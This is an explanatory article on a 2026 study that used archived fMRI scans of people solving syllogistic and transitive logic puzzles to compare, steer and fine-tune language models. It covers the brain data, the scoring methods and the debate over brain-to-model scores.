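# Using human brain activity to improve the logical reasoning of language models: the 2026 Peking and Tsinghua study

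## What did the researchers report?

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. As it processes a text, it produces long lists of numbers, and its answer depends on them. A brain scanner also produces lists of numbers, with one value for each small cube of tissue. Researchers have compared the two since at least 2014, often by testing whether the numbers inside a model can predict the brain activity of people who read the same words. In 2026 a team from two Chinese universities and Microsoft used brain scans of people solving logic puzzles to change the numbers inside language models, and the models then answered puzzles of the same kind more accurately.

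Mingqing Xiao, Kai Du and Zhouchen Lin released *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* as a preprint on 10 June 2026. They list their affiliations as Peking University, Tsinghua University and Microsoft Research Asia. Xiao received a doctorate from Peking University in 2025 and now works for Microsoft, according to the Microsoft Research staff profile *Mingqing Xiao*. The study has since appeared in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*, according to *Nature Machine Intelligence｜不只是「像大脑」，人脑信号还能直接引导语言模型进行鲁棒推理* (2026), a 27 September article by the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin on the web portal NetEase (网易). All figures given below for the study come from the preprint.

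The researchers reported that when people reason, activity in certain regions of their brains has a structure that partly matches the structure inside language models. They also reported that the match is close enough to be useful. Pushing a model's internal numbers in a direction derived from the human pattern can turn a wrong answer into a right one, and training that includes the human pattern as an extra target improves a model more than training on the right answers alone.

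### Old scans and no live connection

The researchers did not connect a volunteer in a scanner to a computer to guide a language model in real time. The headline of the September article, that human brain signals can "directly guide" language models, could suggest that they did.

Xiao and colleagues used existing brain scans instead of recording their own. They downloaded data that Marisa Lytle, Jérôme Prado and James Booth had placed on OpenNeuro, a public archive of brain data, in 2020, and used the scans of ten adults working through 70 puzzles. The adults were solving the puzzles for a neuroscience experiment and had no contact with any language model. Xiao and colleagues use the word "guidance" for a calculation on these stored files. For a further check, they used another public collection, the Human Connectome Project.

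To calculate the correction for a particular puzzle, the researchers need a brain recording of a person solving that same puzzle. For new puzzles, they either reuse an average of the corrections that worked before or use a model that has already gone through the brain-guided training. Neither method requires a new recording.

The models could already solve many of the puzzles, so they did not learn logic from the brain data. The researchers chose ten models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine how a model computes) because models of this size still make enough mistakes on simple puzzles for an improvement to show up.

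### The puzzles

Deductive reasoning means judging whether a conclusion must follow from given premises. The premises do not have to be true in the real world, and the puzzles in the dataset are about things that do not exist.

One kind of puzzle is syllogistic, which means it deals with membership of classes. For example, the premises might be that all blons are pink, all pink things are young, and Ken is a blon, and the task is to decide whether it follows that Ken is pink. It does follow, from the first and last premises, and the one about young things is a distraction.

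Transitive puzzles deal with orderings. For example, suppose Ned is slower than Max, Max is slower than Sam, and Sam is slower than Rob. Is Sam slower than Ned? The answer is no, because the first two premises imply that Ned is slower than Sam. Here too, one premise isn't needed, the one about Rob.

Because the words are invented, people cannot rely on what they already know about them, and the same sentences are less likely to appear in a language model's training text. The people judged the conclusion by pressing one of two buttons. The models received the same premises and conclusion as text, with an instruction to begin the reply with "True" or "False". The researchers scored only that first word, except for one small "thinking" model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The main results therefore concern reasoning that happens inside the network before any of it appears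 as text.

### Inside a language model

All the models in the study are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers, each of which revises them.

A layer does this in two moves. Its attention module lets each token take in information from the tokens before it. When the model reaches "Ken is pink" in the conclusion, for instance, attention can bring forward what the premises contained about Ken and about blons. A second module, the feed-forward network, then works on each token separately. Both modules add their result to the existing list and leave the rest of it in place. For the token at position *i* in layer *l*, the preprint gives the calculation as:

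hᵢˡ = xᵢˡ⁻¹ + Attnˡ(x₁ˡ⁻¹, …, xᵢˡ⁻¹)

xᵢˡ = hᵢˡ + FFNˡ(hᵢˡ)

Here xᵢˡ⁻¹ is the list from the layer below, Attn is the attention module, FFN is the feed-forward network, and xᵢˡ is the list passed to the next layer. The attention output is the Attn term alone, which is what a layer adds by gathering information from elsewhere in the text. The layer output is the whole running sum.

In this study, a representation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one puzzle. The researchers took it at the last token of the input, because there attention can draw on the whole puzzle and the model is about to produce its answer. For the thinking model, they averaged over all the tokens of its written reasoning. A small intervention can matter because of the additive design. If someone adds a few numbers to the attention output of a middle layer, every later layer works from the altered sum, and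 the final answer may flip from "False" to "True".

A model's representations change with every new text, whereas its parameters change only when someone trains it again. Researchers can intervene on either. Steering adds a chosen direction to the representations while the model runs, without changing the parameters. Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further on a small set of examples, which makes a lasting change to its parameters. The usual way to fine-tune a model on puzzles like these is to show it the correct answer, "True" or "False", and adjust the parameters to make that word more likely. Xiao and colleagues compared their own method with this usual one, label training.

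In label training, the correct answer is a single word at the end, which gives no information about what the model's middle layers should look like. A brain scan gives a separate pattern of activity for each puzzle, with hundreds of values instead of one word. If that pattern reflects how a person solved the puzzle, it could serve as a target for the middle layers.

### What the scanner measures

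Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures nerve cell activity indirectly. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood, and the scanner detects the resulting magnetic change in each voxel, a small cube of tissue. The change in blood flow builds up and fades over several seconds. People in the dataset mostly gave their judgement one to three seconds after the conclusion appeared, so an fMRI recording cannot separate the steps of the deduction.

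For this reason the researchers used one value per voxel per puzzle. Together, the values from the chosen voxels form the brain's representation of that puzzle, much as a layer's numbers form the model's. The brain's representation is a blurred summary of where activity rose and by how much. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that faster methods, such as recordings of the brain's electrical or magnetic fields, might one day give guidance on the separate steps.

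The choice of brain regions matters because language and logic seem to rely on different parts of the brain. *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026) reports that Evelina Fedorenko and Hope Kean, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that people with severely impaired language can still do well on tasks that need logical reasoning. Language models learn mainly from text, so it was unclear whether their representations would resemble activity in the brain's reasoning regions, or whether signals from those regions could add anything to what the models had learned from text.

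### Two meanings of "alignment"

The word "alignment" is in the title of the preprint, and it has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

In neuroscience and machine learning, representational alignment is similarity between the internal representations of two systems. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) is about whether brains and language models form similar representations of the same material. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) surveys the wider field. Toneva's essay on using AI models in brain research, *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), presents "brain-tuning", which is further training that brings a model's representations closer to recorded brain activity.

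In AI safety, an aligned system is one that has the goals its makers intend. Such a system need not work anything like a brain, and a model that represents logic puzzles much as people do could still pursue aims that nobody wanted.

The study is about the first meaning. Its main tests measure whether models judge conclusions correctly, and none of its experiments examines a model's goals, honesty or willingness to accept human control. The preprint's abstract ends with the hope of "more robust and cognitively aligned AI", but "cognitively aligned" here refers to processing problems more as people do.

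### Compare, steer, train

The work proceeds in three steps, and each relies on the one before.

The researchers first compared models with brains. They gave ten models the puzzles that the people had solved, fitted a formula that predicts a person's voxel values from a model's representations, and tested it on puzzles they had held back. The score, called neural predictivity, is a share of the best score possible given the noise in the scans. In brain regions that earlier research links to deduction, it averaged about 76% when syllogistic and transitive puzzles were pooled, but fell to about 27% within either kind alone. The lower figure is better evidence about reasoning, since much of the higher one reflects the fact that brains and models both respond differently to the two kinds of puzzle.

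The researchers then steered the models using a method they called neural activation guided representation intervention (NARI). They took puzzles that a model had got wrong and a scanned person had got right. They ran the formula from the comparison step backwards to find a direction in which to push the model's representations so that they would better match that person's brain activity. This corrected 100% of the targeted errors in six models. However, the researchers tried several people's recordings for each puzzle, checked the model's answer as they went, and counted a success as soon as one attempt produced the right word. Because this procedure requires the correct answer in advance, the result can show that the brain data point towards a correction, but it does not measure how a model would do on puzzles it has not seen.

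In the last step, the researchers tested models on unseen puzzles, which used new names and adjectives and put the premises in every possible order. They trained some models on the correct answers and the brain data together, a method called neural activation guided representation fine-tuning (NARF), and compared them with models trained on the correct answers alone. Adding the brain data raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points across ten models, with individual gains ranging from 0.5 to 6.4 points.

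This average is the most useful of the headline results for judging how much brain data might improve a model in practice, because the comparison is with a method that developers already use. It is much smaller than the accuracy gain of "up to 13%" that Xiao and colleagues report in the preprint's abstract. That figure is the best single case, from one model on one type of puzzle, using the best of five training runs on each side of the comparison.

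## Which brain recordings were used, and what do they capture?

The study used brain scans of adults from the OpenNeuro archive (dataset ds003076). These scans are the adult counterpart of a larger collection of scans of children. *A neuroimaging dataset of deductive reasoning in school-aged children* (Lytle, Prado and Booth, 2020) describes the children's experiment in detail. Most of its description also applies to the adults, who did the same tasks in the scanner.

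### Ten adults and 70 puzzles

The archive holds recordings of 17 adults aged 19 to 30, and Xiao and colleagues kept ten of them. They dropped six people whose answers were missing for one of the four scanning sessions or who scored below chance in at least one, and a seventh whose brain image their software could not fit to a standard template. Seven out of 17 is a large loss, but it makes some sense, since the correction methods need recordings of people who solved the puzzle. Because of this selection, the accuracy of the remaining ten is a poor guide to how adults in general would do.

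The experiment had 72 puzzles, 36 syllogistic and 36 transitive, each with three premises and a conclusion. Half of the conclusions depend on all three premises and half on only two. Each syllogistic puzzle involves three classes, one with an invented name such as "blons" and two described by ordinary adjectives such as "pink" and "young". The transitive puzzles combine short names with comparatives such as "slower". Despite the ordinary words, real-world knowledge doesn't help solve the puzzles.

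Xiao and colleagues removed two transitive puzzles whose premises contradicted each other, leaving 36 syllogistic and 34 transitive puzzles. Lytle and colleagues' printed example of a valid transitive problem has the same flaw. It states that Wes is older than Pam, Pam is older than Tim, and Tim is older than Wes, which cannot all be true.

Each puzzle appeared on the screen one line at a time, with the first premise at the start, the second after two seconds, the third after four and the conclusion after six. Earlier lines stayed on the screen, so people could start combining premises four seconds before they saw the conclusion. The premises were in grey and the conclusion in black, to show that it was time to judge. People then had six seconds to press one of two buttons, and a cross appeared for about three seconds before the next puzzle. In the children's version, a voice also read each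 puzzle through headphones.

### How far guessing gets

The ten adults judged 86.4% of the conclusions correctly on average, or about 60.5 out of 70. The ten models ranged from 71.4% (Llama2-7B-Chat) to 97.1% (Llama3.3-70B-Instruct). How to interpret these scores depends on how many of the correct answers were "True". The original design for each kind of puzzle was as follows.

| Form of the conclusion | Answer "True" | Answer "False" | Total |
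|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative ("Ken is pink") | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Negated ("Ken is not pink") | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Both forms | 24 | 12 | 36 |

Someone who pressed "True" every time would therefore score 24 out of 36, or about 67%. Paying attention to the word "not" would not raise that score, because the negated conclusions were split evenly between true and false. On the 70 remaining puzzles, the score would be between 66% and 69%, depending on the answers to the two discarded puzzles.

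The weakest model, Llama2-7B-Chat, got 50 of the 70 puzzles right (71.4%), while answering "True" every time would get 46 to 48. We can't tell from its accuracy alone whether it reasoned with many mistakes or leaned heavily towards "True". The strongest model got 68 right, which no fixed answer could achieve. Xiao and colleagues argue that a range of scores on both sides of the human average gives a meaningful basis for comparing models with brains, which is fair for most of the range but doubtful at the bottom.

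The imbalance also weakens the rule for excluding people. If "chance" meant 50%, a person who always pressed "True" would usually have stayed in the study, though the average score of 86.4% suggests that few of the ten answered this way. Xiao and colleagues later tested the models on new puzzles with equal numbers of every type, so always answering "True" would score only 50% on those.

### From scan to numbers

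A raw fMRI recording is a series of three-dimensional images. In the children's experiment, the scanner took one every two seconds, in 32 slices. Xiao and colleagues cleaned the adults' images with standard software. Because the slices of each image were recorded at slightly different moments, the software shifted them to a common time. It then aligned the images to correct for head movement and stretched each brain to fit a template, so that a given position refers to roughly the same place in everyone. It also blurred the images with a filter 4 mm wide to reduce noise. After this processing, each voxel was a cube 2 mm on a side.

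What remains is a signal that wanders up and down through the whole session, when the study needs one number per voxel for each puzzle. Getting it is difficult, because the blood response to one puzzle can still be fading when the next begins, and each person saw each puzzle only once. The researchers used a toolbox called GLMsingle, which fits a statistical model to each voxel. In outline the model is:

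y(t) = Σₖ βₖ (sₖ ∗ h)(t) + Σⱼ γⱼ nⱼ(t) + ε(t)

Here y(t) is the voxel's signal at time *t*, and sₖ marks when puzzle *k* took place. The curve h describes how blood oxygen rises and falls after a burst of nerve cell activity, and ∗ spreads each event out in time along that curve. The nⱼ are noise patterns, the γⱼ are their strengths, and ε is the part of the signal that the model doesn't explain. The researchers want to find βₖ, the size of the voxel's response to puzzle *k*.

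*Improving the accuracy of single-trial fMRI response estimates using GLMsingle* (2022) describes three techniques that make these estimates steadier. The toolbox selects the curve h for each voxel from a set of candidates, because blood vessels respond differently across the brain. It estimates noise patterns from voxels unrelated to the task. It also uses ridge regression, a form of curve-fitting that penalises large values, to stop the estimates for neighbouring trials from swinging far in opposite directions.

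The toolbox needs repeated events to choose its settings, so Xiao and colleagues treated puzzles of the same design as repeats of one another. They grouped correctly and incorrectly answered puzzles separately, which gave up to 16 groups per person. They also ran syllogistic and transitive puzzles through the toolbox separately, each with its own average response time, because people took different amounts of time to answer the two kinds. Fitting them separately is reasonable, but it could introduce a difference between the two kinds of puzzle that is unrelated to how people reason.

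Response time is also a concern within each kind. If a person takes three seconds on one puzzle and one second on another, the brain areas involved are active for longer on the first, and the estimated response may be larger for that reason alone. *Hierarchical Reconfiguration of Neurocognitive Task Set Representations Mediates Cognitive Flexibility* (2026), which used the same toolbox, removed the effect of response time from each trial's value before further analysis. Xiao and colleagues describe no such step, so the pattern they later use as a target may partly reflect difficulty, since harder puzzles usually take longer.

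### Choosing the voxels

A whole brain at this resolution has far too many voxels to analyze with data from only 70 puzzles, so the researchers narrowed them down in two stages. They started with a mask, a map of the brain areas to keep, from a 2011 meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies of deduction by Prado and colleagues.

Before that meta-analysis, the studies disagreed so much that some researchers doubted whether deduction had its own brain system. But according to *Imaging deductive reasoning and the new paradigm* (2015), a review of the field, Prado and colleagues found a core system across studies, mostly on the left side of the brain. Other regions were also involved, depending on whether the argument was about classes, orderings or "if" and "or" statements.

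Xiao and colleagues drew a sphere around each location that the meta-analysis gave for deduction in general, for class membership and for orderings. The mask covers six regions. Four are in the frontal lobe (the inferior, middle and medial frontal gyri and the precentral gyrus). The other two are the posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, and the basal ganglia, deep inside the brain. The middle frontal, precentral and parietal regions are on both sides of the brain, and the others are only on the left.

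The second stage selected voxels separately for each person, because not every voxel in these spheres is useful in a given person. For each voxel, the researchers compared activity while the person correctly judged a conclusion with activity while the person read premises. This gave each voxel one score for each of the two kinds of puzzle, and the researchers kept the higher one. They then selected the 10% of voxels in the mask with the highest scores for that person.

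The voxel selection doesn't use a language model, so it doesn't favor any model in the later comparison. However, because it keeps the higher of two scores, it includes voxels that respond strongly to only one kind of puzzle, which makes the two kinds easier to tell apart from the brain patterns.

The comparison also differs in more than deduction. While judging, people read a new sentence, made a decision and pressed a button, whereas the premises required only reading. Some of the deduction probably happened while the premises were still appearing, and the comparison subtracts it. The precentral gyrus needs particular care because it contains the strip of cortex that controls the hand. "True" and "False" had different buttons, so a voxel there could carry information about which answer the person gave but not how they reached it. A difference of a few millimetres determines whether the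 spheres extend that far.

### The evidence that logic and language are separable

Using a mask for reasoning only makes sense if reasoning happens outside the brain's language regions. Because the puzzles are presented as sentences, people might solve them by manipulating sentences in their heads.

*The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape of the human brain* (Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev, 2024) reviews the evidence on a set of closely connected language areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. These areas work in the same way whether people read, listen or speak. Damage to them impairs language, and they respond to language but very little to other mental work.

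Monti, Parsons and Osherson (2009) made an early direct comparison of language and logic in *The boundaries of language and thought in deductive inference*. They scanned people judging whether a conclusion followed logically from a premise, and judging whether two differently worded sentences matched on who did what to whom. Only the linguistic judgement activated the classic language regions around the large fold at the side of the brain. Both judgements activated frontal and parietal areas that Monti and colleagues regarded as general support. They concluded that logical inference is not embedded in natural language.

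Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language*, point out that a linguistic task like the one in this comparison also engages brain areas that respond to mental effort in general, which makes it harder to tell what the difference between the two judgements reflects. Their own study, the MIT work, used both brain scans and patients with severely impaired language.

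The researchers located the language areas in each healthy volunteer separately, by finding where the brain responded more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words. Then 23 volunteers judged arguments of an easier form, "if A then B; A; so B", and a harder one, "if A then B; not B; so not A". The sentences are about equally long, so any additional activity for the harder form should come from the deduction. People were slower and less accurate on the harder arguments, but their language areas did not respond more to them. The estimated difference between the harder and easier forms was −0.04 percentage points of signal, compared with +1.55 between sentences and nonsense words.

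Both forms of argument activated the language areas about as much as ordinary sentences do, as one would expect when people have to read. But their activity did not vary with how hard the deduction was. Monti and Osherson had suggested a similar division of labour in a review, *Logic, language and the brain*, in which language only turns the premises into some non-verbal form that other systems then work on.

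Half of the arguments in the MIT study used nonsense words, and the language areas responded no more strongly to arguments with real words. Kean and colleagues speculate that people treat both kinds of word as variables, like *x* in algebra. If so, the made-up classes in ds003076 probably matter little, because a puzzle about blons requires the same reasoning as one about dogs.

The two patients, aged 78 and 50, had extensive damage to the left side of the brain. They could not reliably tell from a sentence whether a diver had splashed a dolphin or a dolphin had splashed a diver. Yet one worked out 39 of 40 hidden rules that turned one list of numbers into another, and the other worked out 19 of 25. On a standard test with patterns of shapes, both scored well above the average for their age.

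This is striking evidence that some abstract reasoning survives without much language, but it is less direct about deduction. The patients could not attempt the verbal arguments because they would have had to read them. Finding a rule from examples is inductive, and the pattern test mixes induction with deduction. Kean and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need purely deductive tasks without words. For the kind of puzzle in ds003076, the evidence comes mainly from scans of healthy people.

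In *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning*, Coetzee and colleagues (2023) used magnetic pulses to briefly suppress part of Broca's area, a frontal language region. Volunteers became worse at a linguistic reasoning task but not significantly worse at deduction. Suppressing an area near the top of the frontal lobe seemed to impair deduction more than linguistic reasoning, although the drop in deduction was too small to be statistically reliable.

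### Deduction and general mental effort

A region that is active during logic puzzles may simply respond to anything difficult. The multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain, becomes active during arithmetic, memory tests and many other demanding tasks. Many scientists had expected it to be central to logic as well, according to MIT's McGovern Institute, which announced the study.

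Kean and colleagues found that the network's response depended on the kind of reasoning. It responded strongly when people searched for hidden rules and when they solved patterns of shapes, but it did not respond more to harder deductive arguments than to easier ones (P > 0.48). A whole-brain search found several frontal and parietal areas that did respond more to the harder arguments, so the scans could detect an effect of deduction.

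By contrast, *A Cortical Surface-Based Meta-Analysis of Human Reasoning* found that the activity common to inductive and deductive reasoning fell on the multiple-demand network. This may be compatible with Kean and colleagues' finding, because a meta-analysis combines locations from many people and can merge two areas that are neighbours in every individual. Kean and colleagues avoided this problem by locating the network in each person. Their comparison is also narrower, since it subtracts any activity that easy and hard deductions share.

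The MIT group has also drawn this boundary differently in two of its own reports. *Deductive and Inductive Processing Dissociate in the Human Brain* (Kean, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2024), a study of 16 people, found 20 regions that responded to harder deductions. When the researchers looked for regions with no response at all to a spatial memory task, they found only two, both in the left frontal lobe, and these responded weakly to induction. A later preprint, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning* (2025), describes a network of frontal areas, separate from the multiple-demand network, that responds robustly to both deduction and induction. Both reports place some deductive reasoning outside the multiple-demand network, but they differ on how specialised those areas are.

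### What this means for the regions chosen here

The MIT results support using a separate mask for deduction. If activity in the language areas and the multiple-demand network does not change with deductive difficulty, neither would be a good proxy for the regions that carry out deduction.

They give less support to this particular mask. Studies in such meta-analyses often compare deduction with a baseline rather than with an easier deduction, as the list of experiments in *Deductive-reasoning brain networks* (2020) shows, so their results can also reflect reading, memory and effort. The mask also covers frontal and parietal areas where the multiple-demand network lies, and the left inferior frontal gyrus, which contains part of the language network. Only two of the 20 regions in the MIT group's 2024 report showed no response to spatial memory, so many of the "reasoning" voxels probably respond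 to general effort too.

The MIT arguments also differ from the transitive puzzles in ds003076. Kean and colleagues call their arguments syllogisms, but they are "if" statements, with no classes or orderings in them. Someone who imagines Ned, Max, Sam and Rob in a line may well use spatial memory, and the MIT group used a spatial memory task to locate the multiple-demand network. The finding that deduction does not engage this network might therefore not hold for transitive puzzles.

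The mask covers more of the left hemisphere than the right, so it may also miss some regions that reasoning depends on. Mole, Ruffle and colleagues (2025), in *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning*, studied where brain damage impairs reasoning and identified a network on the right. Scans show which regions are active during a task, while damage can show which ones are necessary for it.

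For comparison, Xiao and colleagues also extracted voxels from the language and multiple-demand networks, using published masks from Fedorenko's laboratory. They selected the top 10% in each network with the same test as before, which compares activity while judging a conclusion with activity while reading premises. Their "language" voxels are therefore the ones within the language mask that were most active during judgement, and may not be the ones that respond most to language. Fedorenko's group would have picked language voxels by comparing responses to sentences and nonsense words. Because Xiao and colleagues' selection favours whatever the three masks have in common, the comparison between regions is less clean than it appears.

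## Do language models and brains represent the puzzles alike?

No single number in a language model's representation of a puzzle corresponds to a particular voxel in a person's brain, so researchers cannot compare the two directly. Xiao and colleagues instead tested whether one predicts the other, as most of the field does. Of the 25 recent fMRI studies in the review *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, 22 fitted a formula that predicts brain activity from a model's representations.

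### Calculating the score

The researchers first chose which of a model's numbers to use. Each position in a layer's list of numbers is a unit, and even a small model has tens of thousands of units across its layers. In one condition, each model solved the puzzles. In the other, it received only the premises, with an instruction to read them, do nothing and reply "I have read the premises". The researchers kept as many units as a single layer contains, choosing those that responded most to solving as opposed to reading.

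Neuroscientists use a similar procedure to find a region in an individual brain. Here it has the same weakness as the selection of voxels, because solving differs from reading in more than deduction. When solving, the model also receives a conclusion and is about to write "True" or "False" instead of an acknowledgement. Some of the chosen units may respond to those differences rather than to deduction.

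Next, the researchers fitted a ridge regression that predicts each voxel from the chosen units. For one voxel, the regression looks for the weights *w* and the constant *b* that make this sum as small as possible:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here xᵢ is the model's representation of puzzle *i*, and yᵢ is the voxel's response to it. The first part of the sum is the prediction error. The second part penalises large weights, and λ sets how heavily. There are far more weights than puzzles, so without the penalty the formula could reproduce every response it was fitted to and still fail to predict the response to a new puzzle.

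Success on the puzzles used for fitting therefore shows very little, so the researchers fitted the formula on 80% of the puzzles and used it to predict the voxel responses to the remaining 20%. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured responses, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation in which both rise together and 0 for no linear relation. They did this for five different splits and averaged the five correlations for each voxel. To get the raw score, they took the median of these averages across each person's voxels, and then the median across the ten people.

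Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because fMRI responses are noisy. As a last step, the researchers therefore divided the raw score by a ceiling, an estimate of the highest possible score. Each person saw each puzzle only once, so the researchers could not measure the noise by comparing repeated responses. Instead, they followed an established method that uses other people's brain responses.

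They took groups of two to ten people, picked one person in each group as the target, and predicted that person's voxels from the brain responses of the others. Predictions tend to improve as the group grows, so the researchers fitted a curve to the improvement:

v = v₀(1 − e^(−s/τ₀))

In this formula, *v* is the correlation for a group of *s* people, τ₀ sets how quickly the curve levels off, and v₀ is the level it would reach with an unlimited number of people. The ceiling is the average of v₀ over all voxels and all ten people.

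A score of 100% would therefore mean that a model predicts a person's responses as well as data from infinitely many other people could. Any consistent response unique to one person counts as noise in this calculation. The ratio also mixes two kinds of average, since the raw score is a median over voxels and the ceiling is a mean.

### What 76% and 27% mean

Multiplying the ten models' average scores in the reasoning regions by the ceilings gives the approximate raw correlations.

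| Puzzles | Ceiling | Reported score | Raw correlation | Raw correlation squared | Reported score squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 70 | 0.257 | 76% | 0.195 | 3.8% | 58% |
| Syllogistic only | 0.299 | 27% | 0.081 | 0.7% | 7% |
| Transitive only | 0.280 | 27% | 0.076 | 0.6% | 7% |

The last two columns are there because Xiao and colleagues describe the score as the fraction of "explainable variance" that the models account for. Variance measures how widely a voxel's responses spread around their average, and the share of it that a linear prediction can account for is the square of the correlation. The researchers divided one correlation by another and did not square the result. Squaring would turn 76% into about 58%, and 27% into about 7%. It would not change the ranking of models or brain regions, but it would make the models appear to capture much less within one kind of puzzle.

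In a critique of this type of research, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, preferred a measure that is already a share of variance:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model's predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

R² is a stricter measure than correlation. Predictions that rise and fall at the right times but by far too much can correlate positively with the actual values and still be less accurate than guessing the average, which makes R² negative.

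A raw correlation near 0.2 is not a failure in itself, because even other people's brain activity predicts a person's responses poorly (the ceilings are all below 0.3). Xiao and colleagues note that earlier work on language regions had similar ceilings (0.32 and 0.20 in two datasets). Because the ceilings are so low, a modest change in one greatly changes the final percentage.

The ceiling is unexpectedly lower for the pooled puzzles than for either kind alone. If people's brains share a difference in how they respond to the two kinds, one person's brain activity should predict another's better when the kinds are pooled. The extrapolation to unlimited people may overshoot for each kind alone because there is less data, since a fifth of 36 puzzles is only about seven. If the pooled ceiling had been 0.29, in line with the other two, the headline score would have been about 67% instead of 76%.

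### Telling the two kinds of puzzle apart

The raw correlation more than doubles when syllogistic and transitive puzzles are pooled. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of this increase to brains and models both separating the two kinds of puzzle. When they reduced the representations to two dimensions and plotted them, the two kinds fell into partly distinct groups for both models and people.

A small difference in response between the two kinds of puzzle is enough to produce the pooled score. Suppose a voxel's average response is higher for transitive puzzles than for the other kind, by 0.4 of the standard deviation within each kind. A formula given only the kind of puzzle, with no information about the premises, the conclusion or the logic, would then predict that voxel's response with a correlation of about 0.2, which is roughly what the language models achieved.

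Some of the separation in the brain is probably real, since the two kinds of argument involve partly different areas. The separate response estimates and the choice of voxels may have exaggerated it. Xiao and colleagues do not describe how the puzzles were divided among the four scanning sessions. If each session had only one kind of puzzle, any drift in the signal between sessions would also look like a difference between kinds.

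The models had an even easier way to tell the two types of puzzle apart, because each type came with different instructions. The text before a syllogistic puzzle described the premises as relationships among "monosyllabic pseudowords and adjectives", while the text before a transitive one mentioned "imaginary characters with comparative adjectives". The researchers took the representation at the last token, where attention can draw on these instructions as well as on the puzzle.

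As a check, Xiao and colleagues also tested untrained models, which have the same design as the trained ones but random parameters, so they cannot reason or even produce sensible text. The untrained models still scored above zero on the pooled puzzles. The researchers explain that these models kept the trained tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, so differences in wording between the two kinds of puzzle could still lead to different representations. The trained models scored much higher, which the researchers take as a sign that trained models capture more than the differences in wording.

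That conclusion doesn't quite follow for the pooled score. Training makes a model much better at representing what a text is about, so a trained model should separate the two kinds of puzzle more cleanly than a random one, and this alone could account for a higher score. A better comparison would be a formula given only a label for the kind of puzzle. Xiao and colleagues do not report one, but they do score each kind separately, which serves much the same purpose because it removes the difference between the kinds.

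The pooled comparison between brain regions has the same problem. With all the puzzles together, the models predicted the reasoning regions and the multiple-demand network better than the language regions (p < 0.001 for both). Within each kind of puzzle, they predicted the multiple-demand network worst. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this network reflects general demands that vary across the whole set of puzzles. People took different amounts of time on the two kinds, so a network that responds to effort may separate them well for that reason.

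### The match within one kind

The 27% is harder to dismiss, because within a single kind of puzzle the untrained models scored close to zero and the trained models did significantly better (p < 0.001). Something the models learned in training is therefore related to how these ten brains responded. Two base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gave similar results to their instruction-following versions, so the match does not seem to depend on that training.

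The score was also highest in the reasoning regions. For syllogistic puzzles, the models predicted activity there better than in the multiple-demand network (p = 0.001) and the language regions (p = 0.009). For transitive puzzles, Xiao and colleagues report a significant advantage only over the multiple-demand network (p = 0.01), so the evidence that the match is specific to reasoning rather than language comes mostly from the syllogistic puzzles.

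The tests behind these p-values treat the ten models as the sample. A small p-value therefore means that the difference would probably appear with another model of the same sort, not that it would appear with another ten people, since every model was compared with the same brains. The ten models are also not independent. Four are from the Qwen family and three from the Llama family, and models that represent the puzzles in similar ways will also match the same chance patterns in the brain data. These chance matches are large because each split has only about seven test puzzles, and the correlation between two unrelated sets of seven numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.4.

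Averaging over splits, voxels and people removes much of this noise, and the near-zero score of the untrained models suggests the procedure doesn't produce positive scores by itself. Still, the trained models might reach a correlation of 0.08 without representing the deduction as a person does. Puzzles of one kind differ in whether the conclusion contains "not", whether it needs two premises or three, and whether the answer is "True" or "False". A trained model's last token should carry information about all of these, especially the answer the model is about to give. People's brain responses could also vary with them, through effort, response time or the choice of button, which might be enough for the models to predict some voxels.

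The middle layers generally matched brain activity best, and attention outputs usually scored slightly above layer outputs. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reports a similar advantage for middle layers in other studies. These layers come late enough in the model to combine information from several sentences, but early enough that they do not deal only with the next word. The researchers later chose to intervene on attention outputs in the middle half of each model, partly because of these scores.

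### The dispute over brain scores

Researchers have disputed for several years what neural predictivity, often called a "brain score", can show. Much of the argument concerns a 2021 study by Schrimpf and colleagues, who compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. They reported that GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, accounted for 100% of the explainable variance in one dataset, and that models better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting brain activity. They took this as evidence that the brain works by predicting language. Xiao and colleagues calculated their ceiling for explainable variance in much the same way.

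Feghhi and colleagues reanalysed the same recordings. In the main dataset, people read passages of three or four sentences in the scanner. The earlier work had assigned sentences to the fitting and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage often ended up in both. Brain signals a few seconds apart resemble each other whatever the person is reading, so a formula can make better predictions on the test set just by giving neighbouring sentences similar representations.

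Feghhi and colleagues showed how much this matters by building a set of features with no information about language. The features gave every passage its own pattern and made nearby sentences within a passage similar. With random splits, they predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL did, and they accounted for about 82% of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in one experiment and 63% in the other. The choice of split also changed which layers did best, from the early and late layers with random splits to the middle layers when whole passages were held out.

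*Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to dozens of models and all three datasets. When the researchers held out whole passages, sentences or stories for testing, the link between predicting words and predicting brain activity disappeared among models that take context into account. They then tested simple features, such as a sentence's position in its passage and its word count. In one dataset they added static word vectors, which represent each word identically wherever it occurs. In every dataset, these features accounted for more than 80% of the brain activity that GPT2-XL explained. Position and word count alone accounted for nearly all of what an untrained GPT2-XL explained.

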